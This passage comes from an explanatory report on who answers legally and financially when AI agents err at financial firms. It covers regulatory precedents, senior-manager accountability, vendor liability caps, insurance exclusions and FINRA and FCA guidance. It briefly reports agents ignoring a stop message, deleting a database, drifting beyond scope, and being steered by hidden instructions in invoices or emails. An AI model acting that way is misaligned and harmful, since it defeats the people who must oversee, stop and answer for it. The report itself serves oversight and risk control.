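The damage column mixes different kinds of harm, so the ratios are only rough, but Raymond James paid about 16 times what its customers had lost, and Knight paid less than 3% of its own loss. Regulators mostly faulted the firms' controls. The SEC wrote that "a simple double-check" of Knight's new code could have revealed the missed server. Interactive Brokers paid another $650,000 over a charge that it hadn't reasonably designed a mostly automated system, which approved customers for options trading despite warning signs, according to FX News Group's *FINRA imposes $650k fine on Interactive Brokers*.

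Sometimes the error itself breaks a rule. Many of Knight's unwanted orders were short sales, meaning sales of shares it didn't own. A broker must label short sales correctly and have reasonable grounds to believe it can borrow the shares. Knight had done neither, so it also breached the short-selling rules.

Published cases are also a biased sample. If a system fails at a firm with good controls, the regulator may well take no action, and the public never hears of it. The cases are good evidence that missing controls lead to penalties, but they can't show how often good controls prevent them. Missing controls are also much easier to identify after a failure than before.

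### Cases about language-model agents

None of these systems was an agent built on a language model. Knight's router followed rules that programmers had written, Brex's model produced a score, and at Two Sigma a person made the changes. The June 2026 review by Sallis and colleagues includes no penalty over a language-model agent. The lawyers chose only a handful of important cases, so they may have left one out, and regulators may have imposed one since. One case is explicitly about AI, but it concerns advertising. The adviser Delphia paid $225,000 because it had told clients that it used machine learning on their spending and social media data when it had never used the data.

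The review found no such case, but this is weak evidence that agents have behaved well, because enforcement is slow. Knight's penalty came 14 months after the accident, which was quick. Brex settled more than two and a half years after the last suspect approval, and Merrill nearly six years after it closed the gap in its surveillance data. Financial firms began connecting agents to their records only about two years ago, so many cases over early failures would still be under investigation.

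When a case over an AI agent comes, the regulator won't need a new rule. Rule 3110 would apply to a broker whose agent can rewrite client records without review, much as the SEC applied advisers' duties to Two Sigma's open database. Deciding what counts as reasonable testing will be harder. Knight could have found the fault in Power Peg by running a test order through it, because a fixed program repeats its mistakes. An agent might handle a thousand test invoices correctly and then treat a similar one differently, so a clean test is weaker evidence that the agent is safe. A hard limit works for both fixed programs and agents. If Knight had connected its $2 million account limit to the router, orders would have stopped soon after the market opened, whatever was causing them.

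## Which person inside the firm answers for an agent?

The SEC fined Knight Capital, but it charged neither the technician who missed the eighth server nor any of Knight's managers. Regulators, courts and tax authorities can pursue individuals as well as firms. In the UK, financial firms have to say in advance which senior manager answers for what. US law relies more on supervisors and on people who sign documents, such as the chief executive who certifies the accounts or the lawyer who signs a court filing. Agents can now do much of the work that these people vouch for.

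### The UK test of "reasonable steps"

The Senior Managers Regime began with UK banks in 2016 and reached most other financial firms by the end of 2019. It requires the people who run a firm to have the regulator's approval for their jobs, and each has a statement of responsibilities that sets out which parts of the business he or she answers for. Parliament created the regime after the 2008 financial crisis, when many senior bankers avoided penalties by saying they hadn't known what was happening or that a committee had decided.

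To penalise a senior manager for a firm's breach, the FCA or the Prudential Regulation Authority has to show three things:

1. The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
2. The manager was responsible at the time for the activity in which the breach occurred.
3. The manager didn't take the steps that one could reasonably expect of someone in that position to prevent it.

The third point depends on what the manager knew, or should have known, at the time. A separate conduct rule lets senior managers delegate, but only to an appropriate person whose work they oversee. An agent isn't a person, so a manager who gives it a task still needs a human to answer for the task.

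The closest precedent for agents involves an outside supplier. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' records to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. The supplier, SABIS, belonged to the same Spanish group as TSB and relied on dozens of subcontractors. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620, although he didn't run SABIS. The regulator found that he hadn't taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised SABIS properly, and had accepted the supplier's assurances of readiness too easily.

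### Why agents strain the test

Suppose a UK broker uses an agent to match incoming deposits to clients. The senior manager responsible for client money approves it in March, after a month of tests. One night in June the vendor replaces the underlying model without telling anyone, and the next day the agent credits 70 deposits to the wrong clients. The FCA can easily prove that the firm broke the rules, since the client records are wrong, and that the manager was responsible for this area, since her statement of responsibilities covers it. It is harder to prove that she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach, because the agent she tested is no longer the one in use.

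She couldn't have stopped the vendor from changing its model, but she could have insisted on a contract that required notice of changes or let the broker stay on a fixed version. She could also have had staff run the same hundred test deposits through the agent every morning, which would catch a large change in behaviour, though perhaps not a subtle one. The FCA would probably care more about steps like these than about whether she understood how the model worked.

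Tracing the error may be difficult too. If the logs record only that the agent credited a deposit to the wrong client, the manager can't tell whether the fault lay in the new model, the vendor's wrapper or the instructions her own staff wrote. The FCA has to prove its case, but in practice a manager who can't explain what went wrong will struggle to show that her precautions were sensible. Mills expects accountability to become harder to trace as models change and firms depend more on model providers and external agents.

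Firms also have to decide which manager answers for an agent. The regulators see no need for a dedicated AI role, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, so attention often falls on the chief operations function, the senior manager in charge of internal operations and technology. But if the agent posts entries to the ledger, the finance chief answers for the resulting accounts. Each may assume the other is watching the agent. Many smaller firms have no chief operations function, and in a two-partner advice firm the partners answer for everything.

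### What the Mills Review found and the FCA published

Mills drew on 140 written submissions and reports that no firm wanted to change the accountability model, though many were working out how to keep complying as they automated more. Three years earlier, the Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023) recorded that respondents considered the existing regime sufficient for the risks of AI. These views are weak evidence that the regime works for agents, because firms have good reason to prefer rules they already know, and hardly any of them had an agent in 2023.

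Mills agrees that the regime still applies. The law firm TLT's summary, *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, notes that he considers it robust in the operator, collaborator and consultant positions on his spectrum, and that opacity becomes a problem as people delegate more. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026), tools for testing and monitoring AI and clearer guidance on reasonable steps could make firms more confident about adopting advanced systems.

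The House of Commons Treasury Committee had already asked for such guidance in January 2026. Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026) reported that the committee wanted the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much senior managers need to understand the systems they oversee. Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* says the request covered managers' accountability for harm caused through AI and "the level of assurance expected" from them. Davidson (2026), in *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers*, reported that lawyers also wanted an answer, concerned that gaps in the rules could leave managers "on the hook" for AI failings.

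In June the FCA repeated that it would not write new rules for AI and would instead publish examples of good and poor practice later in the year, according to FOW (2026). The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) appeared on 19 October, meeting the committee's deadline. It covers governance and accountability, the treatment of customers, and operational resilience, according to a note by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026).

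David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thinks the paper sheds little light on what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). A good example can help a manager choose a control, but it doesn't tell her how much testing is enough. On 24 November the FCA reminded firms that the obligations for agentic AI stay with the business and its senior managers, as Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reported. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* expect supervision and enforcement to follow from AI failings that the FCA has detected at more than 200 firms. Some managers may therefore learn what the FCA considers reasonable from the penalties it gives other managers.

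The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response* describes reforms meant to halve the regime's regulatory burden while keeping individual accountability robust.

### Supervisors and certifying officers in the United States

FINRA requires a broker to assign each type of business to a registered principal, a manager who has passed FINRA's exams for supervisors and has the authority to supervise that business. The developer behind Interactive Brokers' lending algorithm was not registered. The SEC can also penalise an individual for failing to reasonably supervise "another person" who breaks securities law. The supervisor has a defence if the firm had procedures that should have prevented and detected the violation, and the supervisor followed them with no reason to think they were failing.

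An agent isn't legally a "person", so the SEC would probably build its case around an employee who set the agent up or relied on it. It would then have to decide who supervised that employee. In a 1992 case about false bids by Salomon Brothers at US Treasury auctions, the SEC looked at whether an individual had enough responsibility, ability or authority to affect the employee's conduct. A job title doesn't settle that question. For an agent, the closest equivalent to the power to affect conduct would be the ability to change its instructions or cut off its access.

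Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, chief executives and finance chiefs of companies listed in the US must also certify each quarterly and annual report. They state that, to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood, and that they have evaluated the company's disclosure controls. An executive who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't meet the legal requirements faces up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty if they do so wilfully.

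The words "to their knowledge" protect a finance chief who honestly didn't know that an agent had plugged a gap in the ledger. They protect her less when she certifies that the controls work, because she has little basis for doing so if the agent can post entries and nobody has tested which ones. The company must also disclose any change during the quarter that materially affected its internal control over financial reporting, and giving an agent write access to the general ledger could well be such a change.

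### What a signature promises

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies that the law and the evidence support it, based on "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the Supreme Court treated this duty as personal and held that a court could penalise only the signer, not his firm. A 1993 amendment made the firm jointly responsible in ordinary cases, but the signer is still liable.

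Invented citations are easy to check, because the lawyer can look up each case. Suppose instead that an agent has read 40,000 documents and drafts the sentence "none of them mentions a side agreement". At two minutes a document, rereading them all would take more than 1,300 hours. The lawyer could read a random sample of 1,500 in about 50 hours. If none of those mentions a side agreement, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 80 of the 40,000 documents (0.2%) do. That supports writing "we found no mention of a side agreement", together with an account of how the firm searched, but not the agent's claim that no document mentions one.

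Tax preparers face the same difficulty on a smaller scale. A paid preparer in the US must sign the return. If it understates the tax because of a position without adequate legal support, the preparer can owe the greater of $1,000 or half the fee for the return. For wilful or reckless conduct, the penalty rises to the greater of $5,000 or three-quarters of the fee. Preparers may generally rely in good faith on what a client tells them, but they must ask questions if it looks wrong or incomplete. It would be hard to apply that allowance to a deduction that the preparer's own agent had made up.

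Suppose a tax preparer needs 20 minutes to check a return, and an agent drafts 60 returns overnight. Checking them all properly would take her 20 hours. If she signs them all in an eight-hour day, she has only eight minutes for each, and her signature doesn't show that she spent less time. The firm can hire more reviewers, send out fewer returns or find a quicker check that is just as good. Otherwise, it is asking her to vouch for work she hasn't properly checked.

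### The moral crumple zone

This preparer is in what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that in highly automated systems the nearest human often absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. They made mistakes, but automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand in those conditions.

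At an accountancy firm, the person closest to an agent's work might be a bookkeeper who approves 200 of its drafts an hour. If one of those drafts is false, the log shows that she approved it, but probably not who decided that one person could review 200 an hour.

The Senior Managers Regime makes it somewhat less likely that the blame for an agent's mistake falls only on the person who reviewed its work, because it directs the regulator's attention to the senior manager who could have hired a second reviewer. But a senior manager can also be blamed for something she had little control over. She may have inherited the agent from her predecessor, along with a budget that already includes the expected savings from using it. The reasonable-steps test gives her some protection, since the FCA can't penalise her just for holding the job when something went wrong.

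Naming an agent's owner before deployment, rather than waiting until after an accident to settle whom to blame, gives that person a reason to demand evidence and the standing to refuse if it isn't good enough. A manager who declines to sign because they will have to explain the decision to the FCA is much harder to overrule than an employee with a vague doubt about the agent.

This works only if the owner can refuse to deploy an agent. If the chief executive can overrule her without leaving a record, she takes the blame for agents she had no authority to stop. A board can test this by asking how many agents the owners have delayed or turned down. If the firm has deployed fifty and the answer is none, the owners probably aren't acting as a check. However, an owner who bears the blame and gets none of the savings may block agents that would have done the job better than people do.

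### What a usable assignment contains

An assignment needs a named owner, the power to stop the agent and a dated record of the decision to deploy it. For the broker's deposit-matching agent, it might fit on a page:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of client money operations, by name, with a named deputy. She reports to the senior manager responsible for client money |
| Task | Match incoming deposits to clients. No payments |
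| Power to stop | The owner or deputy can revoke the agent's credential at any hour without asking the vendor or a committee |
| Decision | Approved on 12 March for six months, after 2,000 test deposits |
| Known weakness | Three errors in the tests, all on joint accounts, so staff match those by hand |
| Reasons to decide again | A new model, wider access or a new type of client |

The senior manager and the agent's owner are different people because a large bank may run hundreds of agents, too many for any executive to follow. The senior manager must still oversee the owner. Grant Thornton's *Mills Review*, a note by the accounting firm, recommends writing oversight of AI into senior managers' statements of responsibilities, and CMS's *FCA Mills Review early indications for AI development in financial services* (2026) suggests that these statements may need to cover technical governance.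 Without this written record, the operations chief and the finance chief can each assume that the other is responsible for the agent. At a US broker, the owner may also need to be a registered principal.

The owner must be able to cut off the agent's access, since an agent may ignore a message telling it to stop, as Yue found with her inbox. One person must also be able to do this quickly, and Knight's engineers had no procedure for that. An owner who expects trouble for every false alarm will hesitate, so the firm should tell her in writing that it would rather lose an hour's work than have her hesitate.

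The date matters because the regulator looks at what the manager knew at the time, and a justification written after the accident is weak evidence. The law firm HSF Kramer advises firms to be able to show how senior managers take reasonable steps, and to continue monitoring systems for drift and outliers after deployment. The March approval should therefore have later entries beneath it, including any from the morning after the model changed. The record can also count against the owner. If the tests had shown thirty errors on joint accounts and she had approved the agent without restricting it, the page would be the FCA's best evidence against her, so she has good reason to read the results before she signs.

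## What can the firm recover from the vendor or an insurer?

A firm that has repaired its records, compensated its clients and paid a fine can try to recover some of the money through its contract with the vendor, the general law or its own insurance. Most firms start with the contract, but the big AI companies have written theirs to keep such claims small.

### What the standard contracts promise

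Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. They also exclude some losses entirely, including lost profits, business and data, and these limits apply even if Anthropic was negligent. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement for business customers also capped claims at 12 months' payments, and ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, lists the same cap in the version dated January 2026. The May 2025 agreement lifted the cap for gross negligence (carelessness far worse than an ordinary mistake), but Anthropic's terms have no such exception.

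To recover anything, the firm must usually show that the vendor broke a promise, and these contracts contain few. Anthropic supplies its services "as is" and doesn't warrant that the output is accurate. OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. That warranty might help a customer whose service lacks a documented feature, but it is unlikely to help one whose agent posted a refund to the wrong account.

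Both companies also give an indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's loss, but only for intellectual property claims. Google Cloud offers a similar one. The vendor may pay if a newspaper sues a broker because an agent's letter to clients copied an article, but it won't pay if a client sues because the agent credited his deposit to somebody else. This limit makes some sense, because copyright claims often arise from training data that the vendor chose and the customer can't inspect, while a wrong action also depends on the access and instructions the customer gave.

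Under the May 2025 agreement, the customer must also indemnify OpenAI against outsiders' claims related to the customer's own applications or content, and the cap doesn't apply to this indemnity. If a broker builds a client app on OpenAI's model and an injured client sues OpenAI, the broker may have to pay OpenAI's costs as well as its own.

Other clauses make the customer responsible for checking. Anthropic's customers must decide where human review is appropriate and accept that factual statements in the output need an independent check. The section on agents in OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, makes the customer responsible for the actions an agent takes on its behalf, including payments, and for oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". ConductAtlas dates these OpenAI duties to a change it recorded on 30 September. If a firm claimed for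 a wrong payment, OpenAI could reply that nobody at the firm had been watching the account.

Some users have even less protection. OpenAI accepts no liability for beta services, so a firm should check whether an agent feature is in beta before connecting it to a ledger. Anthropic's consumer terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, cap claims at the greater of six months' payments and $100. An accountant who does client work through a $20-a-month personal subscription could recover at most $120.

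### An invented loss of $1,025,000

Suppose a US broker pays $60,000 a year for an agent, under a contract that caps the vendor's liability at 12 months' fees. The agent overwrites part of the broker's client ledger. The broker spends $150,000 repairing the records and $400,000 compensating clients, and its regulator fines it $475,000. It has lost $1,025,000 and can recover at most $60,000 from the vendor, or just under 6%. The dollar figures are invented, but a cap of 12 months' fees is usual.

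The broker may well recover nothing. Under Anthropic's terms, the vendor could argue that the repair bill is a loss of data, which the contract excludes, and that the client compensation is an indirect loss. The broker would have to arbitrate the dispute in San Francisco (a UK firm would go to Dublin), and its lawyers could easily cost more than $60,000. The cap is also lowest when the agent is new. A broker that pays quarterly and has the accident in its third month has paid only $15,000, so it can't recover more than that.

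If the broker bought the agent from a small software company that uses Anthropic's model, the broker has a contract only with the software company. That company may cap its liability to the broker, and its own claim against Anthropic is capped too.

A vendor could offer more protection at a higher price. If one customer in a hundred suffered a loss like this each year, covering the repairs and client compensation would cost the vendor an average of $5,500 per customer, about 9% of the fee. But a faulty model update could cause the same damage at 1,000 customers on one morning, and the vendor would then owe $550 million, against $60 million in yearly fees.

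### Claims outside the contract

A firm can't escape its clients' claims by blaming the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement fare after he had flown. Another page of the site gave the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow this. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said. A tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" because the argument treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees. Its decisions cover small claims and don't bind other courts, but the same argument would probably fail for a bank too. The tribunal didn't have to decide whether Air Canada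 could recover the money from the chatbot's supplier.

*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether injured people can sue the vendor directly. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used it, and all of them rejected him. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. Mobley says Workday is covered by US employment discrimination law because it is an employer's "agent". The word here has its older legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf and under their control.

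Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, allowed this claim to proceed in July 2024. She found it plausible that employers had delegated part of the job of rejecting applicants to Workday, but rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency (Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). In mid-2026 she largely refused another request to dismiss the case (Fellows, 2026) and also allowed claims under California law to proceed (Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*).

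More than 15,000 people have joined the part of the case about age. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up that group, calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday also said applicants describe the same rejections and silence whether or not the employer had switched on a disputed feature, which 112 employers had and nearly 500 hadn't. The judge will hear the request on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

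Control is the difficult point for Mobley, because an employer can't inspect or direct how the software scores people. Chang (2026) argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that employers keep the right to control the software because they can switch a feature off, overrule a rejection or end the contract, and that this right is enough under the general law of agency. If Chang is right, much the same reasoning could make an AI vendor the legal agent of a bank that uses its product to refuse loans.

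Treating the vendor as the bank's legal agent would help the bank less than its customers. Mobley relies on a statute that mentions agents, but FINRA's supervision rule, for instance, does not mention them. A customer who could sue both companies might collect part of the money from the vendor, but the bank would usually remain liable for what its agent did. The bank might also claim that the vendor breached the duty of care an agent owes its principal, but the contract would limit that claim too, since Anthropic's liability cap covers negligence.

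A firm in the EU with the same $1,025,000 loss couldn't recover any of it under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The maker of a defective product is liable even if it wasn't careless, and it can't use a contract to avoid this. But only people can claim, not companies, and only for death, injury, damaged property, or destroyed or corrupted data. The directive excludes purely financial loss and data used for professional purposes. The firm's clients would rarely benefit either, since a deposit credited to the wrong person is a financial loss. A client would have a better claim if an agent wiped the family photographs from their laptop. The US Congress has not passed any of the proposals to make AI developers liable by statute.

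### What insurance still covers

Professional liability insurance, which Americans call errors and omissions, is the policy most likely to pay for an agent's mistake. It pays when a firm's poor work costs a client money. Many older policies don't mention AI, so they may cover such a mistake by default. According to the law firm Fenwick, insurers call this silent cover and are now trying to end it, as they did with cyber attacks.

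In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced widely publicized optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three, all for general liability policies, which cover bodily injury, damaged property and wrongs such as libel. These exclusions will matter little to a firm whose agent corrupts a ledger. The standard form doesn't count electronic data as tangible property, so general liability policies would seldom have paid for the ledger even without the exclusions.

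An exclusion from the insurer Berkley is a much bigger threat to regulated firms, because Berkley wrote it for professional liability policies and policies that protect directors and officers. It removes cover for any loss "based on, arising out of, or attributable to" the use of AI. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* (2026) quotes the exclusion's definition of AI, which includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. Read literally, that could include a fraud-scoring model from 2015. The exclusion also applies when the policyholder fails to recognise content that somebody else made with AI, so an accountant fooled by an AI-forged invoice might have no cover.

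Nobody knows how many firms have lost cover. Joe Lam, who helped write the Insurance Services Office's exclusions, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM, expects most kinds of policy to get some AI exclusion soon, though she thinks competition may deter some insurers and others may cover AI for an extra premium. No leading court case has settled how to read the exclusions, but Jones Day notes that courts generally read exclusions narrowly. A firm can ask its insurer to drop an exclusion or to keep covering negligence and incidental uses of AI, and it should ask at renewal, before the exclusion takes effect.

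Solicitors in England and Wales are better placed than most to recover from an insurer. Their regulator requires them to hold professional liability insurance on minimum terms, and insurers can't add their own exclusions to that compulsory cover.

Suppose the broker with the overwritten ledger has a professional liability policy with no AI exclusion and a $100,000 deductible, which is the part of a claim the broker must pay. The table is based on the assumption that the vendor pays up to the full cap.

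| Part of the loss | Cost | Vendor pays | Insurer pays | Broker pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing records | $150,000 | $60,000 | $0 | $90,000 |
| Compensating clients | $400,000 | $0 | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| Fine | $475,000 | $0 | $0 | $475,000 |
| Total | $1,025,000 | $60,000 | $300,000 | $665,000 |

With Berkley's exclusion in the policy, the broker would probably lose the $300,000 and pay $965,000. A cyber policy might cover some of the repairs. But many such policies cover losses from a break-in or a system failure, and the insurer could argue that an agent using its own valid password was neither.

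A few companies sell insurance written for AI. The Canadian start-up Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025. According to the Financial Times, the policy would pay only if the AI performed worse than the insurer had expected, for example if its accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. A single error wouldn't be enough, so such a policy might not help a broker whose agent works as well as ever but makes one disastrous deletion. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, links insurance for agents to an audit against its own standard. A firm comparing these products should ask whether they cover a single wrong action, and whether they pay for the firm's own repairs as well as its clients' claims.

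### Why the fine usually stays with the firm

FCA rules forbid a firm to insure itself against an FCA penalty, though it may insure the cost of defending itself. In the US, many policies exclude fines, and firms that settle with the SEC normally agree not to claim the penalty from an insurer. The name a regulator gives a payment doesn't always determine whether insurance covers it. In 2021 New York's highest court held that $140 million the investment bank Bear Stearns paid in an SEC settlement wasn't a penalty for insurance purposes, because the sum reflected its customers' profits from improper trading.

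A firm may not be able to recover a fine from its vendor, even if their contract doesn't cap the vendor's liability. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal stopped the supermarket chain Safeway from recovering a competition penalty from the directors and employees it blamed, because the law had imposed the penalty on Safeway for its own breach. A vendor would probably use the same argument against a bank.

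### Terms worth bargaining for

Negotiated AI contracts are rarely public, so there is little evidence of what firms obtain. According to an unsigned comparison of five vendors on stateofai.pages.dev, large customers can negotiate a higher cap with the vendor whose cap is the least generous.

A firm with that much bargaining power could ask for a separate, higher cap for destructive actions, such as deletions nobody requested. If that cap were five years' fees, the invented broker could recover up to $300,000, or about 29% of its loss. The contract would also have to list data repair and client compensation as recoverable losses, because a higher cap would not help with a loss that another clause excludes. Realistically, only a large bank or a similarly valuable customer will get these terms. A bank that spends $5 million a year already has a $5 million cap on standard terms, though its losses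 could also be far larger than the broker's.

A vendor can more easily agree to give notice of model changes, so a mid-sized firm has a reasonable chance of getting it, especially from a company that builds agents for its industry. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI had to notify customers only of updates that materially reduced what the service could do, and customers then had five business days to decide whether to leave. A new model that matches deposits less accurately might not qualify as such a reduction. A better clause would require 30 days' notice of any new model and let the firm keep the old one while it tests the replacement. Even a two-partner firm can sometimes choose a model version identified by its release date and use it for as long as the vendor keeps it available.

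The firm also needs the agent's logs to find out what happened and to prove a claim. If it runs its own wrapper, it can record every tool call itself. If it rents a finished product, the contract should give it a right to the logs, because a court might not order the vendor to release them. In the Workday case, the two sides disputed who had to hand over applicants' data, and on 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge refused the plaintiffs' request for two key categories of evidence, as CDF Labor Law (2026) reported.

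Finally, the firm should ask the vendor to commit to helping with investigations, with a named engineer, a response time and an agreed price. PocketOS waited more than 30 hours to learn whether its data still existed. The EU's DORA requires the technology contracts of the financial firms it covers, whatever their size, to include help with incidents, free or at a price fixed in advance. A small adviser in the UK or the US will mostly have to accept the vendor's standard terms, but it can compare vendors' terms before it buys and avoid giving the agent access to records it couldn't afford to rebuild.

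## What do financial regulators ask of firms that use agents, and what do the rules leave out?

A firm can pass on little of the cost of an agent's mistake, so it needs to know what regulators expect before anything goes wrong. Financial regulators in the US and the UK have published several texts about agents since December 2025. Most of these describe risks and make suggestions, and ignoring a suggestion doesn't in itself break a rule. The enforceable duties are mostly older ones on supervision, records and the treatment of customers.

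### What FINRA suggests to brokers

Each year FINRA publishes a report on what its examiners have found at brokers and what brokers should watch for. The 2026 edition came out on 9 December 2025 and was the first to discuss the risks of agents, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA's chapter, *GenAI*, lists seven of these risks. An agent may act without a person's approval, or beyond the authority its user meant to give it. It may take so many steps that nobody can trace how it reached the outcome. It may mishandle sensitive data or lack the specialist knowledge the job needs. A badly designed goal may lead it to make decisions that hurt investors. Agents also share the older problems of generative AI, such as invented facts.

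FINRA then gives brokers four things to consider. The second column applies each of them to an agent that reconciles client accounts.

| What to consider | A question the broker might ask |
|---|---|
| How to monitor the agent's access to systems and its handling of data | Which client files did it open today, and did it copy anything out of them? |
| Where to have a person oversee it | Does someone approve an entry that has no supporting document? |
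| How to track its actions and decisions | Can we list every entry it posted on 3 June? |
| How to limit what it can do | Does its credential let it delete an entry? |

FINRA says only that brokers "may wish to consider" whether agents raise new issues for them, and the binding rule is still Rule 3110, which covers supervision. For generative AI in general, FINRA also suggests that brokers store prompts and outputs and record which model version they used and when. Brokers could use that record to check whether the model changed just before an error, provided the vendor discloses the version.

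FINRA's four considerations don't address recovering lost records, which took up Crane's whole Saturday at PocketOS, though brokers' record-keeping rules partly cover this. The passage on agents also doesn't mention instructions hidden in invoices or emails. None of these controls can apply to an agent that an employee has connected without telling anyone. Debevoise advises brokers to train their staff and give them approved tools, so that they have less reason to connect agents secretly.

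In a January 2026 post, Ruppert added that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may lack the predictability that traditional supervision assumes. A new clerk, for example, soon learns that one client always pays late, and asks before changing anything. The post invites brokers to discuss their plans with FINRA, but it creates no new requirements or interpretations of existing ones.

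A quarter of FINRA's member firms have now reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026). In its 2027 report, published on 7 December 2026, FINRA warns that agents can drift beyond their intended scope and make further errors by building on information they made up. Its suggested practices include limiting agents' access, keeping detailed logs of their activity, establishing clear authority to shut them down, and keeping them out of trading, payment and account-modification systems altogether.

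A broker that followed that last suggestion literally couldn't use a trade-execution agent, one of the six types Ruppert had described eleven months earlier. An agent that corrects customers' addresses could probably only draft the change. The broker is free to decide otherwise, but it should write down why and which controls it relies on instead. If the agent then places a bad trade, the examiner will probably first ask why the broker gave it access that FINRA had advised against.

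Investment advisers have had less guidance. Almazora's *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (2026) discusses AI mainly as something attackers use against firms.

### The FCA's page of 24 November

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out expectations for regulated firms, technology companies and social media platforms. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), the FCA is mainly concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale, rather than only giving information. A firm should be able to show that it understands how much autonomy its systems have, what risks they create, and what controls those risks require, both in real time and under stress.

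A payments company might use an agent to release payments that a fraud filter has held. To describe the agent's autonomy, the company would have to state which payments the agent may release without human approval and what else its credential permits. A real-time control might cut the agent off once it has released £500,000 in an hour, whereas a report that a manager reads on Friday would come too late to stop the payments.

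Periods of stress are harder to plan for. Suppose two employees normally review the 300 payments a day that the agent finds doubtful, and a panic brings 3,000. They will either fall days behind or start approving payments without reading them. The company needs to decide beforehand which payments can wait, and who does the work if the vendor's service is down that day.

The page relies on rules that already bind firms, chiefly the Consumer Duty, which requires them to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers. Each published accident widens the range of harm that counts as foreseeable. After the PocketOS accident, a firm could hardly argue that an agent deleting a database was unforeseeable.

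Firms should also prepare for their customers' agents. Albu reports that the FCA wants firms to work out how to recognize an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and how the customer gets help if something goes wrong. They should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs, and what liabilities they would take on. Recognizing an agent is already difficult, since many US banks can't tell whether a customer is directing the agent in their account. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) describes separate FCA advice to consumers, who can approve each transaction or let an agent act within preset limits. A bank that receives an agent's instruction would need to know which of these the customer chose.

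Technology companies have to keep checking whether they need authorisation, because a product can become regulated as it changes. For example, an app that only displays loan rates might later add a button that applies for the loan. The FCA plans to update the page regularly and to hold an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms, technology companies and policymakers. Its examples of good and poor practice, last updated on 1 December, also cover agents. According to *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026), the FCA said in late November that agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

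### The gap in US bank guidance

US banks have had guidance on models since 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance defines a model as a complex method that applies "statistical, economic, or financial theories" to turn data into quantitative estimates, such as how likely a borrower is to default.

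In such a program, the agencies say, a careful bank keeps an inventory of its models and generally validates each one before first use. It has each model's assumptions challenged by people with enough independence and standing to force a change. It then compares the model's estimates with actual outcomes and watches for deterioration. The same principles apply to models it buys from vendors.

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a conventional model, and an agent then reads an applicant's score and payslips and refuses the loan. SR 26-2 covers the model but not the agent, even though the agent is less predictable.

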